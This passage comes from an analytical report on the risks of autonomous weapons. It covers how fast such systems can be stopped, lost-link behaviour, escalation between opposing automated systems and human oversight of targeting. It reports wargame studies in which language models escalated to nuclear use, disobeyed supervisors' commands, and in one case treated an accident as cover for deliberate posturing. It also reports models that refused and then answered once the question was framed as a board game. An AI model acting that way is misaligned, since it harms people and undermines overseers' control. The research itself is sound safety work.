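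A proof relies on the measured position, which may be wrong, and on the specification, which may be a bad one. Even if engineers had proved that the Patriot software applied its missile criteria without error, the Tornado would still have been lost. Image recognition poses a deeper problem because nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show an ambulance. For some neural networks, researchers can prove that slight changes to a particular image will not change the answer. Such a proof protects against some kinds of trickery but does not show that the original answer was right.

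Commanders can avoid part of this difficulty by replacing a limit that no machine can check with a stricter one that a machine can check. The coastal state could let its battery fire automatically only on objects within 20 kilometres of the capital, and require an officer's approval anywhere else. Engineers could enforce that rule with a simple check and prove that the check works. The reconnaissance aircraft at the boundary would then have survived unless an officer chose to shoot it down. But a real bomber crossing at the same place would have got closer to the capital before anyone fired.

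## How quickly autonomous action can be stopped

No test can rule out every breach of a weapon's limits, so the damage depends partly on how long the weapon keeps operating after a breach. The response time of a stop button is only part of that time, because someone must first notice the problem and decide to intervene, and the order must then reach the weapon and take effect.

### Noticing, deciding, transmitting and executing

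Operators often notice a fault only through the damage it causes. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to show how complexity delays the discovery of faults. The control room had about 2,000 alarms. Safety systems and operators reacted within 13 seconds, but the operators took eight minutes to discover that one cooling valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A repair tag had covered one indicator light, and a second light had failed.

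Deciding whether to stop a weapon takes longer when the operator can't tell whether it has malfunctioned or has detected something real, or when only a more senior officer may stop it. The decision can be very quick when the operator has a clear picture and the authority to act. During the 1999 Kosovo air campaign, an American crew was steering a weapon by its camera towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer diverted the weapon into an empty field.

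A stop order is easiest to send over a cable. Scharre notes that the automated defences in use when he wrote were on crewed ships, bases or vehicles, where operators could also disable them by hand. A remote operator depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and on software. A hacker who made a weapon attack the wrong targets might also block the stop order.

An order to stop may be impossible to carry out late in an attack, and stopping can also create a hazard. Reuters reported that during a US Navy test in July 2025, a drone boat stalled off California and another rammed it while officials were trying to fix the software.

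Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), describes an accident in which a towboat captain had no way to take control of the drone boat under tow. An operator on the dock accidentally unlocked the drone's autonomy mode. Its software required it to keep 80 metres from other objects, so it sped away while still tethered and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water. Other crews completed the rescue about three minutes after the trouble began. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their operating mode prominently.

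### Engagements before the halt

The harm an autonomous system does before it is halted is roughly its rate of engagement multiplied by the time it takes to stop. If 200 drones can each engage a target every 30 seconds and stopping them takes 90 seconds, they can make up to 200 × 90/30 = 600 engagements. Halving the delay or allowing only 100 drones to be active at once reduces this to 300, and doing both reduces it to 150.

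Breaking down the delay shows which step is most worth shortening. Suppose the 90 seconds consist of 40 to notice the problem, 30 to decide, 5 to transmit the order and 15 to execute it. A radio link twice as fast would prevent about 17 engagements, while halving the time to notice the problem would prevent about 133.

The figure of 600 is a maximum, because the drones have to find targets and some of their attacks may be correct. If each drone carries a single warhead, the swarm can make only 200 engagements and could finish them in the first 30 seconds. Cutting the delay from 90 seconds to 45 would then prevent no attacks, and the commander could limit the damage only by having fewer drones active.

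Writing about operational risk, Scharre thinks the main danger of an autonomous weapon is the damage it could do before a person regains control, which he calls its damage potential. This depends on how long regaining control takes, how fast the weapon engages targets, how much ammunition it has, how far it can reach and how destructive each attack is.

Scharre illustrates the idea with three weapons that could use the same sensor and software to find radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. A Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall it, but it can hit only one target. A reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could repeat a mistake until it had fired them all. All three might score the same on an accuracy test, although they could do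 very different amounts of damage.

The danger grows when a force uses many identical weapons, because they probably share the same software faults and could fail at the same time. Thousands of people are unlikely to all make the same mistake at once. Scharre therefore values having a person approve each attack, because someone who approves a bad attack can still refuse the next one.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 support this argument only in part, because the halt on automatic firing worked until an operator accidentally lifted it. After the loss of the British Tornado, the Americans kept their Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. Then one battery showed an incoming missile that did not exist, and its operator switched it to "ready". The operator either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic-fire mode, so it fired at once and hit the American F/A-18.

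Scharre argues that a Patriot system no one could stop might have shot down many more friendly aircraft. This is plausible for the fault that led to the Tornado shootdown, since the software could have misidentified other aircraft in the same way. The argument is weaker for the second shootdown, because Scharre himself considers its cause too rare to have recurred.

Multiplying rate by delay also treats every engagement as equally harmful, which may be badly wrong in a crisis. The coastal battery's single shot was enough to alarm the neighbour, and it was fired within four seconds, so a crew that needed ten seconds to stop the battery could not have saved the aircraft. Stopping a system quickly limits the size of an accident but does not prevent the first shot. It could still matter for escalation, because a government will probably find it easier to believe that the loss of one aircraft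 was an accident than the loss of ten.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

People can take many minutes to halt software, even when they own it and can reach it. On 1 August 2012, a trading program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, ran out of control for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the account of the stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

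A technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran Knight's trading program, but not on the eighth. The new code reused a signal that activated an old function still present on the eighth server. That function no longer kept track of how many shares Knight had traded, so it went on sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, the program made more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

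Knight could have noticed the fault before trading began. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a huge position building in one account. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings, did not display the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

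Knight also did badly at deciding to stop the program and at stopping it. It had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old fault on those too.

The delay came mainly from people trying to understand the fault before stopping the program. Transmission was not the problem, since Knight owned the servers and nobody was jamming them. A military unit could avoid this kind of delay with a standing order to halt first and diagnose later, but such an order is much riskier for an air-defence crew under attack than for a stockbroker.

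The SEC also criticised Knight for having no automatic cut-off. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop new orders. An automatic cut-off for weapons could require each drone to stop after one attack until an officer renewed its permission. Even if the radio link failed, the swarm of 200 could then make at most 200 attacks during the 90-second delay, instead of 600.

The comparison with weapons holds best for monitoring and procedure. No weapon attacks 1,500 targets a second, and a crew watching one battery has less to diagnose than Knight's staff did. But a missile strike can't be reversed, whereas Knight could sell its unwanted shares at a loss. Unlike Knight, a military may also face an enemy trying to prolong the fault, so stopping its system could take longer than 45 minutes.

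### When the link is lost

A stop order is useless if it cannot reach the weapon, so designers have to decide in advance what the weapon will do when its link fails. They have four basic options, which they can combine.

| Behaviour after losing the link | Effect under jamming | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | The weapon may still reach its target, but nobody can call it off | Mislead it with decoys or false navigation signals while its operator cannot intervene |
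| Hold position | New attacks stop, and the weapon waits for the link to return or its fuel to run out | Keep it out of the fight, or attack it while it waits |
| Return to base | New attacks stop if the weapon can still find its way | Turn back an attack by jamming, or lead the weapon astray with false navigation signals |
| Disable itself after a timer | Attacks may continue, but only until a known time | Jam the link until the timer runs out |

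Armies have good reason to want weapons that keep operating after losing contact with headquarters. A 2025 article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, proposes giving drones a machine-readable version of "commander's intent", the statement of purpose that lets soldiers carry on when they are cut off. But soldiers can also recognise when that purpose no longer makes sense, and a drone may not. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that it would be harder to work out who was responsible for an attack by a weapon that needs little or no data link. In a crisis, that could make an accident harder to explain to the other side.

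After the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers developed LOCAAS, a small weapon that could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because senior officials thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high. A data link would have let operators intervene after launch, but CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) explains that the link would have added cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

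Stray drones from the war in Ukraine show what can happen when a weapon keeps flying after going off course. By early December, Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days this year, and one had hit a power-plant chimney (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). Ukraine thought Russian electronic warfare might have diverted a drone that crashed in Lithuania and damaged a moving car (Daily Baltic, *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania*, 2026). According to Lithuania's president, Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently also knocked a Russian drone off course before NATO jets shot it down over Lithuania in September (Meduza, *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course*, 2026).

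These cases show that jamming can send a weapon into a country outside the war. They do not clearly test how a weapon behaves after losing its link, because mistakes in setting the route may explain some of them, and a drone can stray without any AI on board. NATO scrambled jets again in November after at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states, an example of the growing concern about the war spilling over that Sytas and Golubkova (2026) describe in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*.

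A weapon can keep flying after it loses permission to attack. Scharre distinguishes three settings for a drone that has lost contact. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" drone may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" drone may choose new targets. Even with the fail-safe setting, a person cannot cancel an attack approved before contact was lost.

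A timer is the simplest way to meet the directive's requirement that a weapon end an engagement it cannot finish in the intended time. If each of the 200 drones stopped 20 seconds after its last valid message, the swarm could carry out at most about 133 more engagements after losing the link. But an enemy could halt the whole swarm with 20 seconds of jamming. With a ten-minute timer, the swarm would keep operating through short bursts of jamming but could carry out up to 4,000 engagements after losing the link, if the ammunition lasted.

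Designers must also decide when a weapon regains its permission to attack. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in August 2026, warns that if a weapon regains full permission as soon as the link briefly returns or one clean position reading arrives, an enemy could switch its jamming on and off to influence when the weapon may fire. Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Permission should return only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, other sensors have confirmed it, or an operator has given new approval.

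An enemy could protect some targets by jamming continuously, because any target that needs outside confirmation stays safe for as long as the jamming lasts. Oktenli replies that a jammed weapon could still navigate, track targets and relay data without permission to attack, and that it might keep permission to attack targets that several independent sensors can confirm, which makes jamming less rewarding.

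### What a fair test would record

A test that starts the clock when an operator presses "stop" leaves out the time spent noticing the problem and deciding to act, which made up most of the delay in the Knight case. A fair test would introduce a fault without warning the crew and start the clock at the first unwanted action. It would time the four stages separately, count the engagements before the last weapon stopped, and repeat the trial under jamming and with many weapons active.

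Average stopping times would hide the most dangerous results. Suppose a drone swarm stops within 10 seconds in 19 trials out of 20 but takes ten minutes in the other. The average is about 40 seconds, yet that one trial accounts for three-quarters of the total time in which the drones could attack. A better standard would limit how often halts are slow, for example by allowing no more than 1% to take longer than 30 seconds. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 trials without a slow halt. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such trials, which is far less practical. The main difficulty would be finding enough crews who did not expect a fault.

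Testers should also record whether a stopped weapon is safe and whether it restarts by itself. Oktenli suggests plotting a weapon's permissions throughout a jamming attack and notes that the Pentagon has not yet made this an explicit standard measurement.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) already includes failure-path testing and run-time checks among its methods. It also states that measures of how people and autonomous systems work together "are not yet comprehensive or mature". Testers would need those measures to assess how quickly operators notice a problem and decide to stop the system. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends turning the Pentagon's broad principles for responsible AI into quantities that testers can measure. Time to stop would be a suitable measure for the principle that a system must be governable.

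No military appears to publish how quickly its autonomous weapons can be stopped. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew the length of a timer would know how long to jam. But a ministry could publish its test method, or state whether a weapon had met a fixed maximum stopping time, without revealing the exact timings.

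## Whether opposing AI systems drive each other to escalate

Stopping quickly limits the damage that one side's machines can do, but it helps less if the other side's automated systems have already reacted to the accident and set off further responses. The coastal state could halt its battery within seconds and still face attacks from its neighbour's machines. How likely this is depends on how strongly each side's systems react to the other's, which researchers have begun to study by having language models play out simulated crises.

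### How an exchange grows or fades

Suppose the coastal state and its neighbour both use automated systems that respond only to the other side's last action. The neighbour's reply is *b* times the size of that action, and the coastal state's reply is *a* times the size. If the coastal state opens with an action of size 1, the neighbour replies with one of size *b* and the coastal state answers with one of size *ab*. After *n* rounds, the coastal state's action has size (*ab*)ⁿ. The actions shrink towards zero if *ab* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

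If both factors are 1.2, each round multiplies the action by 1.44, and after ten rounds it is about 38 times its original size. If the neighbour's factor is only 0.7, *ab* is 0.84, and after ten rounds the action has shrunk to about 17% of its original size. One restrained side can therefore keep the action from growing, if its factor is low enough to offset the other side's. The neighbour's factor must stay below 0.83 against a factor of 1.2, and below 0.5 against a factor of 2.

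In 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs unintentionally drove each other to escalate. One program slightly undercut the rival by setting the price of a biology book at 0.9983 times the rival's price, while the rival's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Together, these rules raised the price by about 27% a day until it reached $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the factors by checking the prices daily. Either program would probably have set sensible prices against a human competitor, and testing the cheaper seller's program alone would have revealed no problem.

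Strict proportionality does not guarantee safety either. If both sides try to match each other exactly but each overestimates the other's last action by 20%, both factors are again 1.2.

Faster replies leave people less time to intervene, though they don't change whether *ab* is above 1. If each reply takes half a day, ten rounds of two replies each take ten days, and diplomats have time to talk. At four seconds per reply, like the coastal battery's, the same ten rounds take 80 seconds.

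The model leaves out most of what makes real crises hard to predict. Forces run out of ammunition, third countries join in, and governments sometimes act for reasons of their own. A government might ignore ten overflights and then respond massively to the first death, so its factor can vary with the level of violence. The model also treats *a* and *b* as fixed, although a rival that notices restraint may become bolder. Although the model cannot forecast a war, a ministry that knows little about its rival's software could still estimate its own factor and try to keep it low enough for a range of plausible rivals.

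### Flash crashes and flash wars

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-documented case of automated systems driving one another to extremes. According to the joint report of the two American market regulators, an investment firm used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to a share index. The firm set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast-trading programs bought the contracts and resold them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the fast-trading programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

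An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted the fall by stopping trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and prices steadied. Economists still dispute how much the original seller was to blame. But the programs mostly did what their designers had intended, so testing them one at a time would probably not have revealed the danger.

The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argued in 2017 that armed swarms could interact in a similar way. Two swarms monitoring each other at close range during a crisis would each have to react within seconds to survive an attack. If one swarm's software classified a glint of sunlight as a missile launch, a fight might start before anyone on either side understood what was happening. Scharre calls such a fight a "flash war". Neither country could test how the two swarms would interact,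 because neither would let the other experiment with its control software.

The argument that opposing AI systems drive each other to escalate is persuasive for the first minute of a clash, but weaker as an account of how a war would develop. In financial markets, fast programs have interacted in ways their owners did not expect. But a fight between two swarms ends when they run out of drones or ammunition, and governments then have to decide what to do next. They would be angry and badly informed, which is dangerous, but people would be making the decision at that point. No war is known to have begun with automated systems reacting to each other.

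The comparison with markets also understates the risk of escalation. When share prices fall far enough, bargain hunters have a reason to buy, which pushes prices back up, but sinking a ship gives nobody a similar reason to restore calm. The exchanges could also cancel thousands of the most absurd trades afterwards, which is impossible with military strikes.

In the two-factor model, a pause by one side always stops the escalation, because the other side then has nothing to respond to. A real neighbour may have its own aims and attack during the pause. Pausing is therefore a sensible default for drones patrolling a boundary, where losing a few would be tolerable, but a much riskier one for a battery that defends the capital.

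RAND, an American research organisation, used a war game to explore these dynamics in a 2020 study of deterrence and "thinking machines". Players represented the United States, its Asian allies and China in a future crisis in which all sides had highly autonomous forces. They signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, because risking people shows more commitment.

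This was one exploratory game, with no comparison game in which the forces had no AI. People decided what the imagined machines would do, so the result partly reflects what those people expected of machines. The game is useful for finding ways things could go wrong, such as a government raising its systems' autonomy to look firm and losing the chance to back down, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

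### Spread within one force

A bad order or a false report can also spread through a single force even if the enemy does not respond. Torges describes an army as a network in which each level breaks its orders down into more detailed ones for the level below. Officers at each level can refuse unlawful orders, question orders that do not fit what they see, and delay reckless ones. Automation removes these checks, starting at the lowest levels. One crewed aircraft can already direct several drones in place of human wingmen, and a lead drone could take an order to suppress a sector's air defences and assign each attack itself.

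In a hypothetical case where a disastrous order passes through three levels of officers, each with an even chance of stopping it, about one unit in eight would carry it out. If machines that always obey replaced the officers, every unit would carry it out. Armies still have good reason to limit officers' independence, because officers who stop bad orders will sometimes stop good ones too.

Torges draws safeguards from nuclear command. Cryptographic authentication can ensure that a force obeys only genuine orders. Containment limits how much of the force any one point of control can reach and avoids shared weaknesses. A third safeguard checks the orders of top commanders, for example by requiring more than one party to approve the use of force. Torges expects commanders to welcome authentication and containment, which protect their control, but often to resist the check on their own orders.

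Containment is the most relevant of these to cascades. The commander of 200 drones could divide them into ten groups with separate servers and keys, so that a hacker who took over one server could misdirect only 20 drones. But if all the groups ran the same targeting software, a decoy that worked on one group would work on the others. Giving each group different software would solve that problem, but it would require ten testing programmes instead of one and might make it harder for the groups to share sensor data.

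Containment makes the first accident smaller but does not change how strongly the two sides react. In the model with both factors at 1.2, if the opening action is cut to a tenth of its size, the exchange still grows but reaches any given size about six rounds later. That delay is valuable if a round takes a day, but it is only about 50 seconds if a round takes eight seconds.

### Language models as opponents

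Rival countries will not test their weapons against each other in a joint experiment, but anyone can test language models this way. Military staffs already use such models to help with planning, so the models' tendencies matter even if no government lets them make decisions.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reports an influential early experiment that is now mainly of historical interest. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design. In each run, one language model played all eight countries over 14 simulated days, and each country chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and ran each one ten times in each of three starting scenarios: neutral, after an invasion,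 and after a cyberattack. They scored actions from −2, for steps such as disarmament, to 60, for nuclear escalation.

All five models escalated at first, none reduced its level of escalation over the course of a game, and all tended towards arms races. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, escalated most. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), but most models occasionally took a violent or nuclear action. The same article describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, in which simulated agents disobeyed their supervisors' commands by launching nuclear strikes.

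Rivera's games show how copies of one model treat each other. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, came closer to a contest between rival systems by matching GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in pairs as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention.

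In 95% of Payne's games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Losing models sometimes fought less hard, but no model ever chose any of the ladder's eight kinds of concession, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model chose it only once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step and the game's accident rule turned it into all-out war. Under this rule, a player's action was occasionally more violent than the player had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. They are the closest equivalent in these experiments to the coastal battery's shot, and the models did not always try to repair the damage. In one game, Claude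 reasoned that its accident could serve as cover for deliberate nuclear posturing.

### When only one side holds back

Payne's games also suggest that one restrained side may not be enough to prevent escalation. In a crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same crisis, a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. The game between GPT-5.2 and Claude reached a level between these two, past the threshold for tactical nuclear use. The outcome depended on the pair, which is consistent with the two-factor model.

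But in games without a deadline, other models learned to exploit GPT-5.2's restraint, and it lost all four. When the scenario set a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated sharply and won six games out of eight. One side's low factor can therefore raise the other side's, and may itself rise once defeat is close.

These numbers are small, and the scenarios with deadlines also had different plots, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The game always produced a winner, but in a real crisis both governments might prefer a draw to the risk of nuclear war. A model that lost some territory by holding back might have given its country the better outcome. Payne's results give good reason to doubt that restraint always calms a rival, but they are weak evidence about whether restraint is wise.

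### Multiple-choice crises

A benchmark that puts one question to one model cannot show how opposing systems respond to each other, but it can measure the model's inclination to escalate at a single step much more precisely than a wargame can. Researchers can ask thousands of questions and vary one detail at a time.

CSIS and the AI company Scale AI built two such benchmarks. For the earlier one, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios, a quarter of them about escalation. They varied the countries in the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions. They took the single most likely answer from models with published weights and averaged five runs for the others.

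The escalation scenarios measured how often a model recommended using force, threatening it or doing neither. Qwen2 72B and the small Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were among the most restrained. The available options also affected recommendations. Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards force when the only alternative was not to use it, but mostly chose a threat when that was an option.

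The later benchmark, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight newer models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

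The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would therefore sometimes get a nuclear threat by chance. Consistency did not imply restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

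The country being advised affected the answers more than most changes of wording did. Averaged over all the models, nuclear options made up 31% of the answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Two governments that bought the same model could therefore get very different advice in similar situations. Some of the difference may reflect real doctrine, as when models cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. In the 2025 benchmark, models had recommended more force to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. The two benchmarks measured different things with different models, so their results don't contradict each other, but they do mean there is no simple correction for a model's national bias.

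### What the prompt contributes

Critics say this research mostly measures the effect of its prompts. Elbaum and Panter tested that by rebuilding Rivera's game with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. They used the neutral start and ran each version ten times. With the original instructions, the average escalation score was 6.37 per country. When they told the model playing each country to write a private note about ways to de-escalate before acting, the score fell 57% to 2.76 and there were no nuclear attacks. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, almost to zero cut the score by 48%. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

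Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that a careful user can make a model much less aggressive with almost no effort. But all eight countries received the calming instruction, so both sides' factors fell together. A ministry can instruct only its own model, and its rival may be telling another model to win. Running the same game with one restrained country and seven unchanged ones would be a better test, and an inexpensive one. Even with the calming instruction, the level of escalation rose over the 14 days, reaching 6.5, compared with 11.1 without it. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals.

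Prompt wording can also push models toward escalation. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, played through a crisis over Greenland. They chose escalatory actions 10.7% of the time with the basic prompt and 28.6% of the time when the prompt encouraged them to think in terms of coercion. A prompt that invoked fundamental norms of international law brought the rate back down to 10.9%.

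The language in which a model reasons can affect whether it chooses a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose rival could not retaliate. Each model made one decision after nine scripted rounds. Touchent tested four languages and three levels of strategic need, with 30 runs of each combination. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. When its side was already winning easily, it launched in 40% of the English runs, but adding an instruction to write out its analysis in English, which few officers would expect to affect the advice, raised this to 93%.

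GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and the results are far apart.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, nuclear benchmark | Advise a real nuclear-armed state by choosing one of five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead an invented state against another nuclear power over many turns | At least tactical use in 64% of its games |
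| Touchent | Advise a side that must win, against a rival that cannot retaliate | 93% to 100% of runs, depending on language and scenario |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one when answering a question. Even so, asking how escalatory GPT-5.2 is makes little sense without specifying the task. A ministry would have to test the model with its own instructions, documents and settings.

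### Comparisons with people

An escalation score is hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done in the same position. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 48 teams, made up of 214 national-security experts, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. In the second move, the teams had to respond after an AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate such teams in 80 games per configuration, and compared how often people and models chose each action.

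GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models did not resemble the experts more closely. The models' simulated teams were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon do automated targeting. Adding the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often, perhaps because the list put protecting American lives first.

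Lamparth and colleagues also told the models to simulate players with extreme characters, such as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", and found no significant difference in the results. This is a serious weakness for anyone who hopes to use a model to predict how a particular rival would respond, because the model's estimate of the rival's factor is probably unreliable if it doesn't reflect the rival's character.

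*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared several models with human participants over successive rounds of geopolitical scenarios. Both the people and the models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Some of the escalation in other studies may therefore come from the scenarios rather than the models. Rivera's games and the CSIS benchmarks had no human players, so their results cannot be used to separate these two causes.

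A larger human sample would help, but it would not establish a correct answer, because experts disagree about what to do in a nuclear crisis, and experts in a game know that nobody will die. Several of the models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike. They took part only after Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game, and that framing may have made them more likely to launch.

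### What a passing score would certify

These tests give better grounds for rejecting a system than for approving one. If a planning assistant recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five on the same question, the ministry has found a fault in that configuration, even if the scenario is unrealistic. A clean result proves much less. For example, Claude Sonnet did not launch in any of its 30 Japanese runs of the scenario where its side was already winning, but this shows with 95% confidence only that the launch rate for that prompt was below about 10%.

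Results also go out of date quickly. Jensen and colleagues limit their nuclear findings to the versions they tested. By November, Vals AI was evaluating GPT-6 Astra, while the newest OpenAI model in these escalation studies was GPT-5.4. This favours benchmarks that a computer can rerun after every update over games that need a group of experts. But the multiple-choice format can exclude answers that models would otherwise give. When the researchers let models reject all the options in a sample of arms-control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing cooperation with conditions attached.

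Comparisons between candidate models are more reliable than absolute scores. If two models answer the same scenarios under the same instructions, most of the test's artificiality affects both. A ministry could reasonably use such a test to choose the less aggressive planning assistant, or to check that an update had not made its current one more aggressive. It would have to test each kind of decision separately, because in the nuclear benchmark Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but rejected arms-control cooperation more often than most of the others.

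No current test can certify that a system resists cascades, because testers don't have the rival's software or the officials on both sides who might follow or ignore the systems' advice. A ministry could still run its own system against a range of stand-in opponents, including very aggressive ones, add accidents like those in Payne's games, and report how often the system answered an action with a more violent one. This would be sounder than calculating the average factor by which violence rises or falls with each response, because that average depends on invented scores. Rivera's scale gave a nuclear attack 60 points, and a scale that gave it 600 could make the same moves appear to escalate instead of subside.

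## Whether a person who can intervene will do so

When armed forces promise that a person will make the final decision, they rely on that person's ability to reject bad advice from a model. But a person who can reject bad advice may not do so. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

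### What real intervention needs

Intervention is formal when a procedure includes a step at which someone must approve an action or may object to it. An inspector can confirm this by looking for the button and the log entries. Intervention is real when the person at that step would probably stop a bad action. That person needs several things:

- Time to examine the recommendation before the result is irreversible.
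- Independent information, meaning a source that does not share the machine's errors. An officer who checks a target against the same outdated map that misled the software will only confirm the mistake.
- Enough understanding of the system to know where it tends to fail and what its confidence scores mean.
- Authority to refuse without first having to persuade a superior.
- No penalty for refusing. Officers who take the blame for every missed target, but not for the bad strikes they approve, will learn to approve.

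Americans for Responsible Innovation imagines a naval intelligence officer whose targeting system reports an attack boat with 94% confidence. She has time to read the number, but not to ask what accounts for the other 6% or whether the radio signal and the picture came from the same boat. She approves the strike, and the system records her approval just as it would record a careful decision.

The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover systems that intercept incoming rockets and missiles. The five-second figure comes mainly from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form a minimal picture of their surroundings, and extra time kept helping until about seven seconds. Five seconds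 may be enough to notice that something on a screen looks wrong, but not to find out whether a building is a school. Crews also sometimes need other things more than time. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute, and full communications with headquarters would probably have helped them more than a few extra seconds.

Short deadlines also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Published Australian doctrine sets no standard for judging a commander who has less than 90 seconds to act on an AI's recommendation, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Such a commander could take the blame for a bad strike without having had a fair chance to prevent it.

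### In, on and out of the loop

People debating policy usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system gathers information, decides and acts. A person is in the loop if the system cannot act without their approval, on the loop if it acts by itself while they watch and can interrupt it, and out of the loop if they cannot intervene once it has started.

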